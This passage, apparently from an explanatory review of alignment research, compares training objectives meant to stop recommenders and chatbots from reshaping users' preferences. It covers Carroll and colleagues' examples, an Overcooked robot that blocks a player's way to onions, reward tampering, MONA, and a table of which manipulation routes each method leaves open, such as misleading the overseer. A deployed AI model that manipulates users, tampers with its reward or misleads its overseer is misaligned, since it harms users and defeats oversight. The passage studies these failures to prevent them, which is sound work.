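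Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, so an objective that receives only the structure and the scores has to treat the two alike. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, because they judge Diana a better guide to her own interests when she is energised than when she is tired, and Bob a worse guide to his after his conversion. Someone who values Diana's right to be left alone might judge her case differently.

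Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table shows what each recommends for three people. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy content, Diana starts out tired, and Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Whose evaluation counts | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converts Bob, nudges Diana | Leaves him alone |
| The person at the end | Converts Bob, nudges Diana | Makes him a poet |
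| The person at the start | Leaves both alone | Makes him a poet |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Leaves both alone | Makes him a poet |
| The person at each moment, with no change to their natural course allowed | Leaves both alone | Leaves him alone |
| The person now, with the future ignored | Leaves both alone | Makes him a poet |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
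| Every possible version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves both alone | Leaves him alone |

Every fixed rule in the table that nudges Diana also converts Bob. The two rules that leave both Derek and Bob alone do nothing in any of the three cases. Designers could get the preferred answer each time by choosing one version of the person, but they would have to decide each case separately. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept excessive caution or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

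They consider the fourth row the closest match to Farquhar and colleagues' method, although such matches depend on simplifying assumptions. The choice of baseline hardly mattered on the simulated news site, but it would matter much more for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, because their purpose is partly to change people.

As with recommendations, scoring by initial preferences can reward a system for keeping people's tastes fixed. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps someone play the cooking game Overcooked. The player cares about the score and at first enjoys only delivering plates, but comes to like onions more by handling them. A robot that scores by the player's original tastes can gain by blocking the player's way to the onions, even when using them would help the player win. A path-specific objective would avoid this too, because it would also predict the player's actions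 from their original tastes.

A critic might object that the numbers in Bob's example are wrong, because if Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could rate his conversion low enough to outweigh any later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and each could keep adjusting his ratings to outweigh the other's forever. This seems a valid criticism of adding up ratings from different versions of a person. Still, the examples show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would fail in practice, and there are other possible objectives besides these eight. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences should count.

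### When removing the incentive is enough

The main argument for influence-blind training is that it stops the system from searching for ways to manipulate people. Suppose one reply in 10,000 would manipulate a user into giving a higher rating. Ordinary training can find that reply and make it the system's usual behaviour. If training doesn't reward the manipulation, the system should produce it only about once in 10,000 replies, unless manipulative replies also tend to score well for other reasons.

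In an example from a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, a site suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. The chance for a first panda post is only 40%, but a user who reads it will click every later panda post. Five cat posts earn an average of 0.97 clicks, while five panda posts earn 0.4 × 5 = 2, so ordinary training favours pandas. An influence-blind system doesn't account for the effect of reading the first panda post and gives every panda post a 40% chance of a click. Its estimate for five panda posts is only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

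The system no longer has an incentive to turn people into panda enthusiasts, which is a real benefit. But according to the same comment, if every available post changed people's opinions, the system would change them whichever post it chose.

Removing the incentive is most likely to be enough when ordinary behaviour rarely does harm, users don't already reward harmful behaviour, and people broadly agree on the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is most plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the mechanism that computes the reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The reward mechanism seems the better candidate, because hardly anyone would object to leaving it unchanged. In Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting task, the best decoupled agent tampered no more often than an agent with nothing to gain from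 tampering.

Therapy talk does not meet the condition about users, and the simulated news site does not meet the condition about ordinary behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as a matter of degree that depends on the case, so designers would need to measure how much harm a system does without an incentive to influence anyone.

### Paths cut and paths left open

Several of the methods in this table are closely related. Farquhar and colleagues treat both the use of predicted clicks and decoupled approval as path-specific objectives, the first with a fixed-state baseline and the second with the agent's own policy as the default. Selecting between trained systems can also restore the incentive for influence, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

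| Method | Path it cuts | Path it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | From an action to reward through the listed states | Side effects on those states, and influence through states not on the list |
| Reward for predicted clicks | From changed opinions to reward | Changes in opinion as a side effect, and predictions learned from people already influenced |
| Penalty on preference shift | Part of the path from changed preferences to reward | The rest of that path, and keeping tastes fixed to protect the score |
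| Hindsight simulation | From a chatbot's claims to the expected result of a choice | Charm, changed preferences, and lies that the outcome does not expose |
| Decoupled approval | From tampering to a higher score for the action that tampered, if it raises all scores equally | Tampering that raises the scores of some actions more than others |
| MONA | From an action to the rewards of later steps | Misleading the overseer who approves the current step |
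| Context swapping | From a learner's effect on users to its own next score | Returning to users it influenced earlier |
| Reward only for unread answers | From readers' reactions to reward | The effects of answers that people do read |
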